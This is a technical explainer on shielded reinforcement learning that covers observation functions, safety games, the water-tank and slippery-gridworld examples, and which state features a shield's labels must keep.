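# Observation functions and state abstraction in shielded reinforcement learning

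## What is a shield, and what does an observation function do in it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a reward. While learning, the agent has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know, and some of these may do damage. A shield stops the agent from taking unsafe actions, both during and after training. Most shields use only a short label with the facts about the environment's state that matter for safety. The observation function maps the full state to this label.

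*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the shielded learning framework, building on earlier work that attached shields to other kinds of software. One of its experiments shows the weakness of the obvious alternative, punishing the agent for accidents. A simulated car learned to drive around a block and received a penalty for every crash into a wall. It was still crashing at the end of the simulation when it had no shield, but with one it never crashed and learned faster.

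### The model and the rule

The definitions in this section use the example of a robot that moves on a floor of five by five cells. The cells at column 4, row 3 and column 5, row 1 are pits, with rows counted from the south. Three parcels lie on the floor, and the robot earns a reward for each one it collects. It can go north, east, south or west, but the floor is slippery, so a move carries it one cell with probability 0.9 and two cells with probability 0.1. The slide ends if the robot hits a wall or falls into a pit.

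The standard model for such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, an initial state and a transition function P. For every state s and action a, P(s, a) is a probability distribution over next states that depends only on s and a. In the example, a state consists of the robot's cell and which parcels it has collected, so there are 25 × 2³ = 200 combinations. If the robot goes east from column 2, row 3, written (2, 3), it reaches (3, 3) with probability 0.9 and falls into the pit at (4, 3) with probability 0.1.

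A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case, it assigns an action to each state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general definition, in which a policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each history of states and actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, usually with less weight on later ones.

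The requirement "never fall into a pit" applies to the robot's whole run, and it must be written in a formal language before a shield can enforce it. The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false in a given state. The example needs only one, *pit*. A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true there, so L(s) = {pit} if the robot is in a pit and L(s) = ∅ otherwise. A run s₀, s₁, s₂, … then produces a trace L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and a formula is true or false of the trace. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has operators for time. X p means that p holds at the next step, F p that it holds now or at some later step, G p that it holds at every step, and p U q that p holds until q does. The robot's requirement is written G ¬pit.

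This formula is a safety specification because every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Once the robot has fallen, nothing it does later makes G ¬pit true. "The robot eventually collects a parcel" is not a safety specification, because the robot could still collect a parcel after any finite number of steps without one, so no prefix is bad. A deadline turns this kind of goal into a safety specification. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a delivery drone that has to reach its target within 30 minutes.

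Every safety specification in LTL has a finite automaton that reads the trace label by label and recognises violations. For G ¬pit it needs two states: it starts in *ok*, stays there while it reads ∅, and moves permanently to *error* when it reads {pit}. Rules about duration need more states. In one of the gridworlds that Alshiekh and colleagues built, the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In LTL this is G ¬(bomb ∧ X bomb ∧ XX bomb), and the automaton needs four states: one each for zero, one and two steps on a bomb, plus the error state. Alechina and Logan point out in their lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, that the size of the automaton can be double exponential in the size of the formula. Conventions differ between papers. Alshiekh and colleagues mark the safe states of the automaton, and a run is good if it never leaves them,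 whereas the automaton that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use accepts exactly the bad prefixes.

### Before the agent or after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action in the learning loop. A pre-shield (formerly "preemptive") gives the agent a list of allowed actions at each step, and the agent picks one. A post-shield (formerly "post-posed") passes on the agent's chosen action if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. If the robot is at (2, 3) and the shield allows no risk, a pre-shield lists north, south and west. A post-shield lets these three moves through and replaces east with one of them, such as north.

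The shield doesn't allow east even though the pit is two cells away, because the robot might slide. An action is safe only if the agent can still satisfy the specification afterwards, whatever the environment does. Finding the safe actions amounts to solving a game against the environment. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a map from states to sets of actions. This is enough for G ¬pit, but for the bomb rule the shield must also track the automaton's state, since a cell that is harmless on the first step may be forbidden on the third.

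Many real systems cannot exclude every accident, but a shield can still limit risk by using a threshold. The risk of an action is the probability of violating the specification after taking it, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. Going east from (2, 3) has a risk of exactly 0.1, because a robot that arrives at (3, 3) can turn back and avoid the pits from then on. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on a slippery gridworld much like the robot's, with lava in place of pits. Only a small number of accidents occurred with either shield. An agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

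A shield is sound if every policy it permits meets the specification. A shield can easily be made sound by blocking nearly everything, so researchers also want it to be minimally restrictive, meaning it blocks no more than its model and the specification require.

The choice between the two positions is mostly practical. Some learning algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, and for these a pre-shield is the simple solution. A post-shield needs no such version and works even on an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy. But if the agent chooses east and the shield sends the robot north, it is unclear which move should get the credit for the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss either punishing the choice of east or crediting it with the reward for moving north. Either way, the shield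 has to stay on after training, because punishment does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, and crediting east with the reward for north gives the agent no reason to avoid them. Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action that the shield carried out.

It also helps if the agent submits a ranking of several actions, from which the post-shield takes the first safe one. On a 15 by 9 grid with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues found that only the agent that ranked three actions and was not penalized for corrected ones learned the optimal path.

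### Three maps that start from the same state

The shield in the example uses the robot's cell, although the specification mentions only *pit* and the state also includes the parcels. A shielded agent involves three functions of the state, which papers often conflate. The labelling function gives the propositions used in the specification. The observation function, f, gives the label that the shield reads. The third function gives the agent's input.

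For the robot, all three can differ. The labelling function has two values, {pit} and ∅. The observation function returns the robot's cell and leaves out the parcels, so it has 25 values. The agent's input could be a picture from a ceiling camera, which shows the robot and the remaining parcels. If the shield had only the current value of L, it could not tell the cells outside the pits apart, and no action would be safe in all of them, because each of the four moves leads into the pit at (4, 3) from one of the neighbouring cells. The camera picture contains more than the shield needs. It includes the parcels, which don't affect whether the robot falls, and the shield would first have to extract the robot's position from the pixels.

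Published experiments have the same structure. Examples are the car experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues and the Pac-Man experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), where a shield protects the player from the ghosts that chase it.

| | Robot | Car (Alshiekh and colleagues) | Pac-Man (Jansen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | in a pit or not | crash into a wall or not | caught by a ghost or not |
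| Shield reads | the robot's cell | which side of the car is less than 60 pixels from a wall | positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts |
| Agent reads | camera picture | x and y position, cosine and sine of the heading | distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision is imminent, whether a ghost is one step away |

Either the agent or the shield can have the more detailed input. For the car, the agent receives the exact position and heading, while the shield receives only a coarse warning about walls. In Pac-Man, the shield receives exact positions and the agent receives three coarse features.

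The terminology in the literature is confusing. Alshiekh and colleagues call the same function f: S → L, where L is their set of labels, an "observer function", a "labeling function" and an "abstraction function" at different points. They also write the specification over actions and the same labels that the shield reads, so in their formal definitions one map serves both the specification and the shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use two separate maps, a labelling function L: S → 2^AP, where AP is the set of atomic propositions, and an observation map α: S → Ξ, where Ξ is the set of labels for the shield.

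When the two maps are separate and the shield treats all states with the same label as one, α(s) = α(s′) must imply that L(s) = L(s′) and that the same actions are available in s and s′. The label then determines the truth of every proposition in the specification, so there is a function L_α with L(s) = L_α(α(s)) for every state s. The robot's cell meets this requirement, but its row alone would not, because row 3 contains a pit as well as four safe cells. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also impose a condition on the transition probabilities, which matters once the shield has to predict what happens next.

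"Observation" has another meaning in the study of partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), which are MDPs with a hidden state. An observation in a POMDP may be random. Each state has an emission probability for each possible observation, as with a sensor that reports the correct cell 95 times out of 100 and a neighbouring cell the other five. POMDP papers often call this table of probabilities an observation function too. A shield's observation function is deterministic, so a given state always has the same label, though the next label is still uncertain because the next state is. A deterministic function can still hide information, as f hides eight combinations of parcels behind every cell. This does no harm if the hidden information doesn't affect safety. If it does, the shield faces a hidden-state problem, which needs its own methods.

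### Why shields use abstraction at all

The main reason is the number of states. Shields get their guarantees from model checking and related techniques, which go through the states of a model systematically. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the time this takes grows linearly with the size of the graph when the shield tolerates no risk, and linearly with the number of states, actions and steps ahead when it works with probabilities. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. With 20 parcels on the floor instead of three, the robot's MDP would have 25 × 2²⁰ states, about 26 million, while the shield would still need only 25 labels.

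Pac-Man has the same structure, with dots in place of parcels. Jansen and colleagues estimate that the full model of the classic maze has about 10⁵⁰ states. Removing the dots, which affect the score but not whether Pac-Man is caught, leaves about 10¹². That was still too many for a single computation, so they looked only ten steps ahead, treated each ghost separately and checked many small models of roughly a million states each. The largest maze, with four ghosts, took 269,426 runs of the model checker and about five and a half hours on one processor. The shield raised the average score in that maze from −129 to 340, but the agent won no games with or without it, because looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded.

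In their 2025 survey, Könighofer and colleagues write that the best shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, and that real applications may demand far more. They cite a later paper by the Pac-Man group for the figure of billions. In the Pac-Man experiments, at least, handling so many states meant splitting the problem into parts and limiting the horizon.

Abstraction also reduces how much one has to know about the environment to build a shield. A reinforcement learning agent typically starts without a model of its environment, and a shield for the full MDP would require one. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Nobody knows how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn it. To build the shield, one only needs to know that the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second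 when the valve is open and that the outflow is never more than 1 litre per second.

The shield's guarantee holds only relative to the abstract model. Könighofer and colleagues list this limitation among the key points of their survey. Suppose oil spilled near the western wall makes it possible for the robot to slide three cells, but neither the labels nor the model include oil. At (1, 3) the shield still lists east as safe, so the robot can move east and slide into the pit at (4, 3).

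## How is a shield computed from labels instead of full states?

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from an observation function f: S → L, a specification automaton and an abstract model of how the labels in L can follow one another. They combine the model and the specification into a game between the agent and its environment. They then find the positions from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, and the shield allows the actions that keep the game in those positions. This computation doesn't use the full state s, and at runtime the shield needs only the label f(s) and the agent's last action.

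This use of games is older than shielded reinforcement learning. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) reduced the construction of shields for hardware designs to games of the same kind.

### An automaton for what can happen

The abstract model is an automaton that reads pairs of an action and a label. It accepts a sequence of pairs if it never leaves its set F_M of accepting states. It is an abstraction of an MDP if it accepts every sequence that the MDP can produce under the observation function f.

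The specification automaton reads the same pairs, but it accepts the sequences that are permitted, whereas the abstract model accepts those that are possible. The shield must ensure that every sequence that remains possible is permitted.

The abstract model may also accept sequences that never occur in the MDP. This is why a small automaton can represent an MDP with infinitely many states or unknown probabilities. The model specifies which labels can come next, but not how likely each one is. If the robot from the earlier example goes east from (2, 3), the model shows only that it may arrive at (3, 3) or in the pit at (4, 3), without the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

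In practice, designers make the model err on the side of caution. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues built shields for cars in the driving simulator CARLA, where positions and speeds are continuous. Their discrete model overestimates how fast a car accelerates and underestimates how well it brakes.

### The water tank as two automata

The main example of Alshiekh and colleagues is the hot water tank introduced earlier. It holds 100 litres, and each step lasts one second. Given the limits on inflow and outflow, the level changes by 0 to +2 litres per step when the valve is open and by −1 to 0 litres when it is closed. The specification forbids the tank from overflowing or running dry. To limit wear, it also requires the valve to stay in its new position for three seconds after every switch. For closing, the LTL formula is G((open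 ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), which means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for two more steps.

The observation function maps the full state to one of 100 one-litre intervals of the water level, from 0–1 to 99–100. The abstract model has one accepting state for each interval. With the valve open, the level can stay in its interval or move up one or two intervals. With the valve closed, it can stay or move down one. Any other change takes the model to an error state.

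The specification automaton has six accepting states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been in that position for one step, two steps, or three or more. The valve may switch only after three or more steps. An early switch leads to the error state, and so does a level below 1 or above 99 litres, which leaves a margin of one litre at each end. The automaton therefore distinguishes only three ranges of the level, so it can detect a level violation only once it has occurred.

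### The safety game

A position in the game is a pair (q, q_M), where q is a state of the specification automaton and q_M is a state of the abstract model. In each round, the agent picks an action, the environment picks a label, and both automata move accordingly. For the tank, a position consists of the valve's recent history and the level, which gives 6 × 100 = 600 combinations. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all violations into one error state and all departures from the model into another, so their game has 602 states.

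The agent wins if the game stays forever in the set of safe positions,

F^g = (F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M)),

where Q and Q_M are the state sets of the two automata and F is the set of accepting states of the specification automaton. The first part contains the positions in which the specification still holds. The second contains those in which the environment has done something that the abstract model excludes.

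Papers differ on whether the environment or the agent moves first. In the formal definition by Alshiekh and colleagues, the environment picks a label and then the agent chooses an action, so the label describes the current state. In their diagrams of the tank, however, each transition pairs an action with the level that follows it. The agent also moves first in Alechina and Logan's work and in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022), which uses the same tank. Either order works if the automata are written to match. But combining the formal definition with the automata from the diagrams would give the shield the next level before the action is chosen, so it would allow too many actions. In the rest of this example, the agent moves first.

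The winning region W is the set of positions from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm starts with all safe positions. It then removes every position in which each action could lead, for at least one label, outside the remaining set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. What remains is W, and the shield reads the allowed actions off it:

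Allowed(g) = {a ∈ A : δ(g, a, ℓ) ∈ W for every label ℓ ∈ L},

where δ(g, a, ℓ) is the position that follows g after action a and label ℓ.

The size of the game is the product of the sizes of the two automata, so a complicated specification makes the game larger and slower to solve. Cano Córdoba and colleagues built a game for two cars at an intersection that has about 1.15 million combinations of distances and speeds. For their scenario with a car and pedestrians, computing a zero-delay shield took 0.8 seconds.

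For the robot, the algorithm removes only the two pits, because each of the other 23 cells has at least one move that cannot end in a pit. The tank is more interesting because operating the valve can commit the agent several steps in advance.

### Solving the game for the tank

In the first round, the algorithm removes positions from which the next forced step could break a limit. If the valve has been open for only one or two steps, it must stay open for another, which may add 2 litres, so the algorithm removes positions with levels above 97. If the valve has been closed for one or two steps, it must stay closed for another, which may drain 1 litre, so the algorithm removes positions with levels below 2.

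The second round removes positions that could lead to those. If the valve has been open for one step, it must stay open for two more, which may add 4 litres, so this round also removes levels above 95. Likewise, if the valve has been closed for one step, the level must be at least 3 litres. A third round removes nothing more, because the agent has a safe action in every remaining position.

| Valve position | Steps it must still hold | Levels in the winning region (litres) |
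|---|---|---|
| open for 1 step | 2 | 1 to 95 |
| open for 2 steps | 1 | 1 to 97 |
| open for 3 or more steps | 0 | 1 to 99 |
| closed for 1 step | 2 | 3 to 99 |
| closed for 2 steps | 1 | 2 to 99 |
| closed for 3 or more steps | 0 | 1 to 99 |

The limit for opening the valve follows from the first row. One second after the agent opens the valve, the level may have risen by 2 litres and must be at most 95. The shield therefore blocks opening above 93 litres, the value that Alshiekh and colleagues report. Adding up the whole commitment gives the same limit, since three steps of at most 2 litres each raise the level from 93 to at most 99.

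At low levels, the shield must keep the tank from running dry. Once the valve has been closed for three or more steps, the agent may leave it closed if the level is at least 2 litres. Below that, another closed step could take the level under 1 litre, so the shield allows only opening. The agent can close the valve again only at 4 litres or more, because the level may drop by 1 litre in each of the next three steps. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same limit. In their game, if the agent closes the valve at a level between 3 and 4 litres, the level can fall through the intervals 2 to 3 and 1 to 2 and reach the error state. This may not happen, since the outflow can be zero, but the shield has to allow for the worst case.

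The same level can thus be safe or lost depending on what happened before. At 96 litres, the agent is safe if the valve has been open for three steps and lost if it has been open for one. The shield uses the specification automaton as memory to distinguish these cases. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) shows how much memory a shield needs when the specification limits speed, acceleration or higher derivatives of a position. Storing the last k states is enough to enforce a limit on the k-th derivative, and the paper proves that this bound is tight. A speed limit therefore needs one stored state and an acceleration limit needs two.

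A post-shield uses the same winning region and also needs a fixed replacement action for each position in W. In their tank experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues used a post-shield that took less than a second to compute. They tested two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, on a tank whose energy use had several local minima. Both found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but much sooner with it.

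### The price of the worst case

Because the game has no probabilities, the shield treats an unlikely accident like a likely one. Waga and colleagues describe a version of the tank measured in whole litres. In each step, an open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres with equal probability, and 0 or 1 litre flows out with equal probability. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, the tank is full after three steps only if the inflow is 2 and the outflow 0 each time, which has probability (1/4)³ = 1/64, or about 1.6 percent. A shield computed from the game blocks the action, but a shield with a risk threshold of 2 percent would allow it.

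Könighofer and colleagues report two drone experiments in their 2025 survey. In the first, a delivery drone shared a grid with a second drone, which they modelled as actively trying to collide, so the safety guarantee holds however the second drone actually behaves. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. In the second experiment, wind blew the drone off course with a probability of 5 percent. A shield that tolerated no risk over the next 20 steps sent the drone on a long detour around a building. With shields that allowed a risk of 3 or 5 percent, the drone took a shorter path between the buildings and earned a higher reward.

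### When the environment leaves the model

The second part of F^g counts a position as won once the abstract model has reached its error state. Alshiekh and colleagues merge these positions into a single "paradise state", from which the agent always wins.

This rule makes the environment lose whenever it leaves the model, which restricts the analysis to behaviour that the model allows. Without it, the environment could win by picking the label "0 to 1 litre" a second after the tank held 50 litres. No action would then be safe at any level, and the winning region would be empty.

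At runtime, the rule can permanently disable the shield. Suppose someone pours a five-litre bucket of water into the tank when it holds 50 litres. The level rises by more than the model allows, so the game enters the paradise state and never leaves it. Every action there leads to a winning position, so from then on the shield allows both opening and closing at every level, even at 98 litres, and stops enforcing the three-second rule. The guarantee still formally holds, because it covers only environments that conform to the model, but the agent loses its protection when the model turns out to be wrong. In their lecture, Alechina and Logan call the paradise-state rule a "debatable choice".

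Sometimes the accident happens in the same step as the departure. If the robot starts at (1, 3) and slides three cells on spilled oil, it lands in the pit at (4, 3), but the game records a win because the robot has also entered the paradise state.

A shield can keep operating after a departure, although the theory allows it to stop. In the tank, the label alone determines the state of the abstract model, so the shield could resume from the new level. If the bucket was a single event and the new position is in the winning region, the original guarantee applies again from there. If the new position is outside that region, the shield has no safe action. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback then, such as braking, landing or allowing only the least risky action.

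In the pedestrian experiment by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, rounding errors in the discrete model occasionally led the game to positions with no allowed action. No safety violation followed in their tests, but their proof doesn't cover these cases.

*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes another approach, by Fulton and Platzer, which restricts the agent to provably safe actions as long as the environment behaves as the proof assumes. Once it doesn't, the agent may also choose actions that the proof would rule out. If the proof covers only some of the states, the method can measure the agent's distance from them and use that distance in learning to guide the agent back. This makes unsafe behaviour less likely but does not exclude it.

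### Why the shield is correct

By a correct shield, Alshiekh and colleagues mean a sound one that always allows at least one action. Their proof follows the game along any run that the MDP, the agent and the shield can produce together:

1. The game starts in the winning region W. If it doesn't, no shield can guarantee the specification for this model.
2. Whenever the game is in W, at least one action keeps it there for every possible label. The shield's list is therefore never empty.
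3. The agent picks an action from the list, so the next position is in W too. By induction, the game never leaves W.
4. Every position in W is safe. At each step, therefore, either the specification automaton is in an accepting state or the environment has left the abstract model.
5. The environment cannot leave the model, because the model accepts every sequence that the MDP can produce. Hence the specification automaton never reaches its error state.

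The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so it holds for both trained and untrained agents. It also does not use the MDP's probabilities, so a single shield is correct for every MDP that the abstract model covers. These include all tanks whose flows stay within the stated limits, regardless of what their heaters consume.

Only the fifth step depends on the real environment. If the model leaves out something that can happen, the first four steps still hold but no longer rule out a violation.

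### Why it blocks no more than necessary

The shield is also minimally restrictive, which Alshiekh and colleagues call "minimal interference". Suppose the shield blocks an action a in position g. Then a label that takes the game out of W could follow a. The abstract model must accept this label, because any label it rejects would lead to the paradise state, which belongs to W. From the new position, the environment can force a violation within finitely many steps, whatever the agent does.

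To show that blocking action a was necessary, Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second MDP from the abstract model. Its states are pairs of a model state and a label. After each action, the next pair is drawn uniformly at random from those that the model allows. Every finite sequence of labels that the model allows for the agent's actions therefore has a positive probability, including those that force a violation. If the agent takes a in this MDP, no later choice by the agent or the shield can reduce the probability of a violation to zero. A shield that has to be correct for every MDP covered by the model must therefore block a.

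In game terms, the shield implements the maximally permissive winning strategy, which Cano and colleagues define as one that allows every path that any other winning strategy allows. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that post-shields built on this strategy are also minimal, whichever safe replacement actions they use. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the argument beyond safety specifications to GR(1), a fragment of LTL that can also require something to happen again and again. No strategy can ensure such a specification from outside the winning region, so the shield has to block every action that leads out of it.

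The proof shows only that the blocked action is unsafe in *some* MDP covered by the model, which may not be the real one. For example, if a tank's open valve always lets in 1 litre per second, the level rises by at most 3 litres while the valve has to stay open, so the agent could safely open it at 96 litres. The shield still blocks opening above 93 litres, because the abstract model also covers tanks with an inflow of 2 litres per second. If the designer builds the lower inflow into the model, the limit rises to 96.

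The narrower model gives the agent more freedom but covers fewer tanks. If the valve can let in 2 litres after all, a tank at 96 litres may reach 102 before the agent is allowed to close it. The opposite extreme is a model that accepts every sequence of labels. It is a valid abstraction of every MDP with these labels and actions, but it allows the tank's level to drop from 50 litres to zero in one step, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists.

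## Which features of the state must the labels keep?

The water tank's specification automaton distinguishes only three ranges of the level, so a designer might give the shield three labels: "too low" (below 1 litre), "in range" (1 to 99 litres) and "too high" (above 99 litres). But if the shield uses only the current label, no action is guaranteed to be safe when that label is "in range", because opening the valve is dangerous at 98 litres and closing it is dangerous at just over 1 litre.

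Memory helps only for a while. Suppose the shield knows that the tank holds exactly 50 litres at the start, and drop the three-second rule for the valve, which makes the task easier. The shield can then keep track of the lowest and highest possible levels. Each second with the valve open raises the highest possible level by 2 litres. It doesn't raise the lowest, because an inflow of 1 litre and an outflow of 1 litre cancel out. Each second with the valve closed reduces the lowest possible level by 1 litre but leaves the highest unchanged, because the outflow may be zero. After m open and n closed steps, in any order, the shield knows only that

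50 − n ≤ level ≤ 50 + 2m.

The upper bound never falls and the lower bound never rises. To be certain that the level stays between 1 and 99 litres, a controller can open the valve for at most 24 steps and close it for at most 49, so no controller can guarantee safety beyond 24 + 49 = 73 steps. The label doesn't help, because every level between the two bounds is "in range" until a violation becomes possible.

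Alshiekh and colleagues list only these three labels for the tank, although their abstract model uses one-litre intervals. With only these labels, the shield could not enforce its limits of 93 and 4 litres.

But the shield doesn't need all 100 intervals. Nine labels are enough if they divide the range at 1, 2, 3, 4, 93, 95, 97 and 99 litres. The level rises by at most 2 litres per step and falls by at most 1, so it cannot jump over any of the narrow bands near the limits. Solving the game with these nine labels and the three-second rule gives the same limits as before. The exact level makes no difference to the shield between 4 and 93 litres.

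### Two states with one label

With the three tank labels, the failure is easy to notice because no shield exists. A shield with a risk threshold can fail less visibly. Suppose the robot's parcels are heavy, so a loaded robot slides two cells with probability 0.2, while an empty one always moves one cell. The observation function still returns only the robot's cell. Going east from (2, 3), two cells from the pit, has a risk of 0 for an empty robot and 0.2 for a loaded one, but both states have the same label.

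One way to get a single number is to average. If the robot is empty on 90 percent of its visits to (2, 3), the average risk is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

A shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows the move, even though the move carries four times the permitted risk for a loaded robot. Using the worst case instead, max(0, 0.2) = 0.2, would block it.

Another weakness of the average is that its weights, 0.9 and 0.1, depend on the agent's policy. An untrained robot moves around aimlessly and is usually empty when it reaches (2, 3). But it earns its reward by collecting parcels, so it will arrive loaded more often as it learns. Once it is loaded on more than a quarter of its visits, the average risk exceeds the threshold, but the labels do not show this change. If it is loaded on nine visits out of ten, the average risk is 0.18.

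The worst case doesn't depend on the policy, so it remains valid while the agent learns. But using it means the shield also stops an empty robot from making a harmless move. If the label also records whether the robot is loaded, the shield can block the move only when the robot is loaded. This increases the number of labels from 25 to 50.

Averaging is nonetheless the standard way to build an abstract MDP. The usual reference is Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. Let P(ℓ′ | s, a) be the probability that the next state has label ℓ′ when the agent takes action a in the full state s. The abstract model then uses

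P̄(ℓ′ | ℓ, a) = Σ w(s) · P(ℓ′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all states s with label ℓ, and their weights w(s) add up to 1. A natural choice for w(s) is the share of visits to label ℓ that are visits to s. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022), which is about estimating a policy's return from recorded data, defines the weights in this way and writes them as w_π, since each policy π has its own.

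Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that fixed weights are an oversimplification. Their example has four states, two actions a₀ and a₁, and deterministic transitions. Two of the states share the abstract state B. An agent that chooses its actions at random is in each of these two states equally often, so the averaged model gives a₀ a 0.5 probability of leading from B to another abstract state, A. But if the agent has just come from A by taking a₁, a₀ always leads back to A. The agent can also stay in B for any number of steps by repeating a₁, and the effect of a₀ afterwards still depends on where the agent came from, so no fixed number of past steps is enough to predict the next abstract state correctly.

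### When states can share a label

The weights no longer matter if all states with the same label behave alike. Li and colleagues define five kinds of abstraction, and the strictest, model-irrelevant abstraction, requires this. Two states may share an abstract state only if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to each abstract state with the same probability. This condition is also called bisimulation.

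The other four kinds preserve less of the MDP and can merge more states. The same three researchers, Walsh, Li and Littman, summarise what each kind guarantees in a later paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Here, the value of an action means the expected return after taking it.

| States that share a label agree on | Is the best abstract policy optimal in the full MDP? | Does Q-learning on the labels find an optimal policy? |
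|---|---|---|
| rewards and probabilities of the next abstract state | yes | yes |
| the value of every action under every policy | yes | yes |
| the value of every action under an optimal policy | yes | yes |
| the best action and its value | yes | yes, though the values may not converge |
| the best action | not always | not always |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a gridworld in which a state consists of two coordinates, a colour and a counter. An abstraction that preserves all optimal action values keeps the coordinates and the colour. One that preserves the best action and its value needs only the coordinates. One that preserves only the best action needs a single coordinate, but standard planning algorithms that use it find a policy that is not optimal in the full MDP.

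The last two kinds are unsuitable for a shield, which has to judge every action the agent might choose, not just the best one. The third kind would work if it used risk instead of value, since two states with the same risk for every action have the same allowed actions. However, the designer would have to calculate the risks in the full MDP before merging any states, and labels are used to avoid that calculation. Model-irrelevance concerns only single steps, so a designer can often check it from a description of how the environment works.

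For safety, the condition on rewards is unnecessary. Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, replace it with a condition on costs. They work with constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), in which each action has a cost C(s, a) as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a bound ĉ. An observation function f is cost-model-irrelevant if f(s₁) = f(s₂) implies, for every action a and every label ℓ′,

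C(s₁, a) = C(s₂, a) and P(ℓ′ | s₁, a) = P(ℓ′ | s₂, a).

The weighted sum in the abstract model is then an average of equal numbers, so the result is the same for all weights and therefore for all policies.

The definition also covers the probability of an accident. If the cost is 1 the first time the robot falls into a pit in an episode and 0 at every other step, the expected cost equals the probability of falling. Parcels that don't affect sliding don't change where a move leads, so the label can omit them. With heavy parcels, the probability that going east from (2, 3) leads into the pit is 0 or 0.2, depending on whether the robot is loaded, so the empty and loaded states must have different labels.

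A weaker condition can be enough for a shield based on the worst case. The tank's one-litre intervals don't meet the stronger one, since a tank with 50.9 litres is more likely to reach the next interval than one with 50.1 litres. The shield is still sound, because the abstract model includes every interval that the level could reach from either amount. But when the abstract model contains probabilities, a difference between states with the same label can make the calculated risk too low. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine a condition on merged states with a worst case over all transition probabilities consistent with the available data.

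### Following the arrows back from the cost

Checking the condition for every pair of states would mean going through the full state space. Simão and colleagues avoid this with factored MDPs, in which a state is a list of variables and the model specifies each variable's parents, the variables that directly influence its next value.

The label consists of the values of the cost's ancestors. These are the variables on which the cost directly depends, the parents of those variables, the parents of those parents, and so on until there are no more to add.

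Simão and colleagues prove that these labels always meet the condition. Suppose two states agree on all ancestors. Their costs are equal, because the cost depends only on ancestors. The probability of the next label ℓ′ is a product with one factor for each ancestor X,

P(ℓ′ | s, a) = ∏ P(next value of X | parents of X in s, a).

The parents of an ancestor are also ancestors, so they have the same values in both states, and each factor is the same for both. The variables outside the set don't affect the result because the probabilities of all their possible next values add up to 1.

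In the original robot example, the cost depends on the robot's cell. The next cell depends on the current cell and the action, and no arrow leads from the parcels to the cell, so the cell is the only ancestor. The poster by Simão and colleagues gives a similar example, in which a system that keeps a taxi from running out of fuel does not need the passenger's position. Rules with memory fit the scheme if the state of the specification automaton counts as a variable. In the water tank, the ancestors are then the level, the valve's position and the time since the last switch.

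The abstract model produced by the rule can range from a single label, when the cost depends on nothing in the state, to the size of the original model, when every variable is an ancestor. The rule can also keep more than the condition requires. In the heavy parcels example, each of the three parcels influences how the robot slides, so all of them are ancestors and the rule keeps all 200 states. Yet 50 labels satisfy the condition, because it only matters whether the robot carries anything. Simão and colleagues acknowledge that their abstraction is not necessarily the most compact.

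The rule also doesn't determine how finely the labels should divide a variable. The three tank labels divide the right variable, the water level, but too coarsely.

An arrow missing from the model is a more serious problem. A designer who doesn't know that heavy parcels make the robot slide would draw no arrow from the parcels to the cell, so the rule would discard the parcels.

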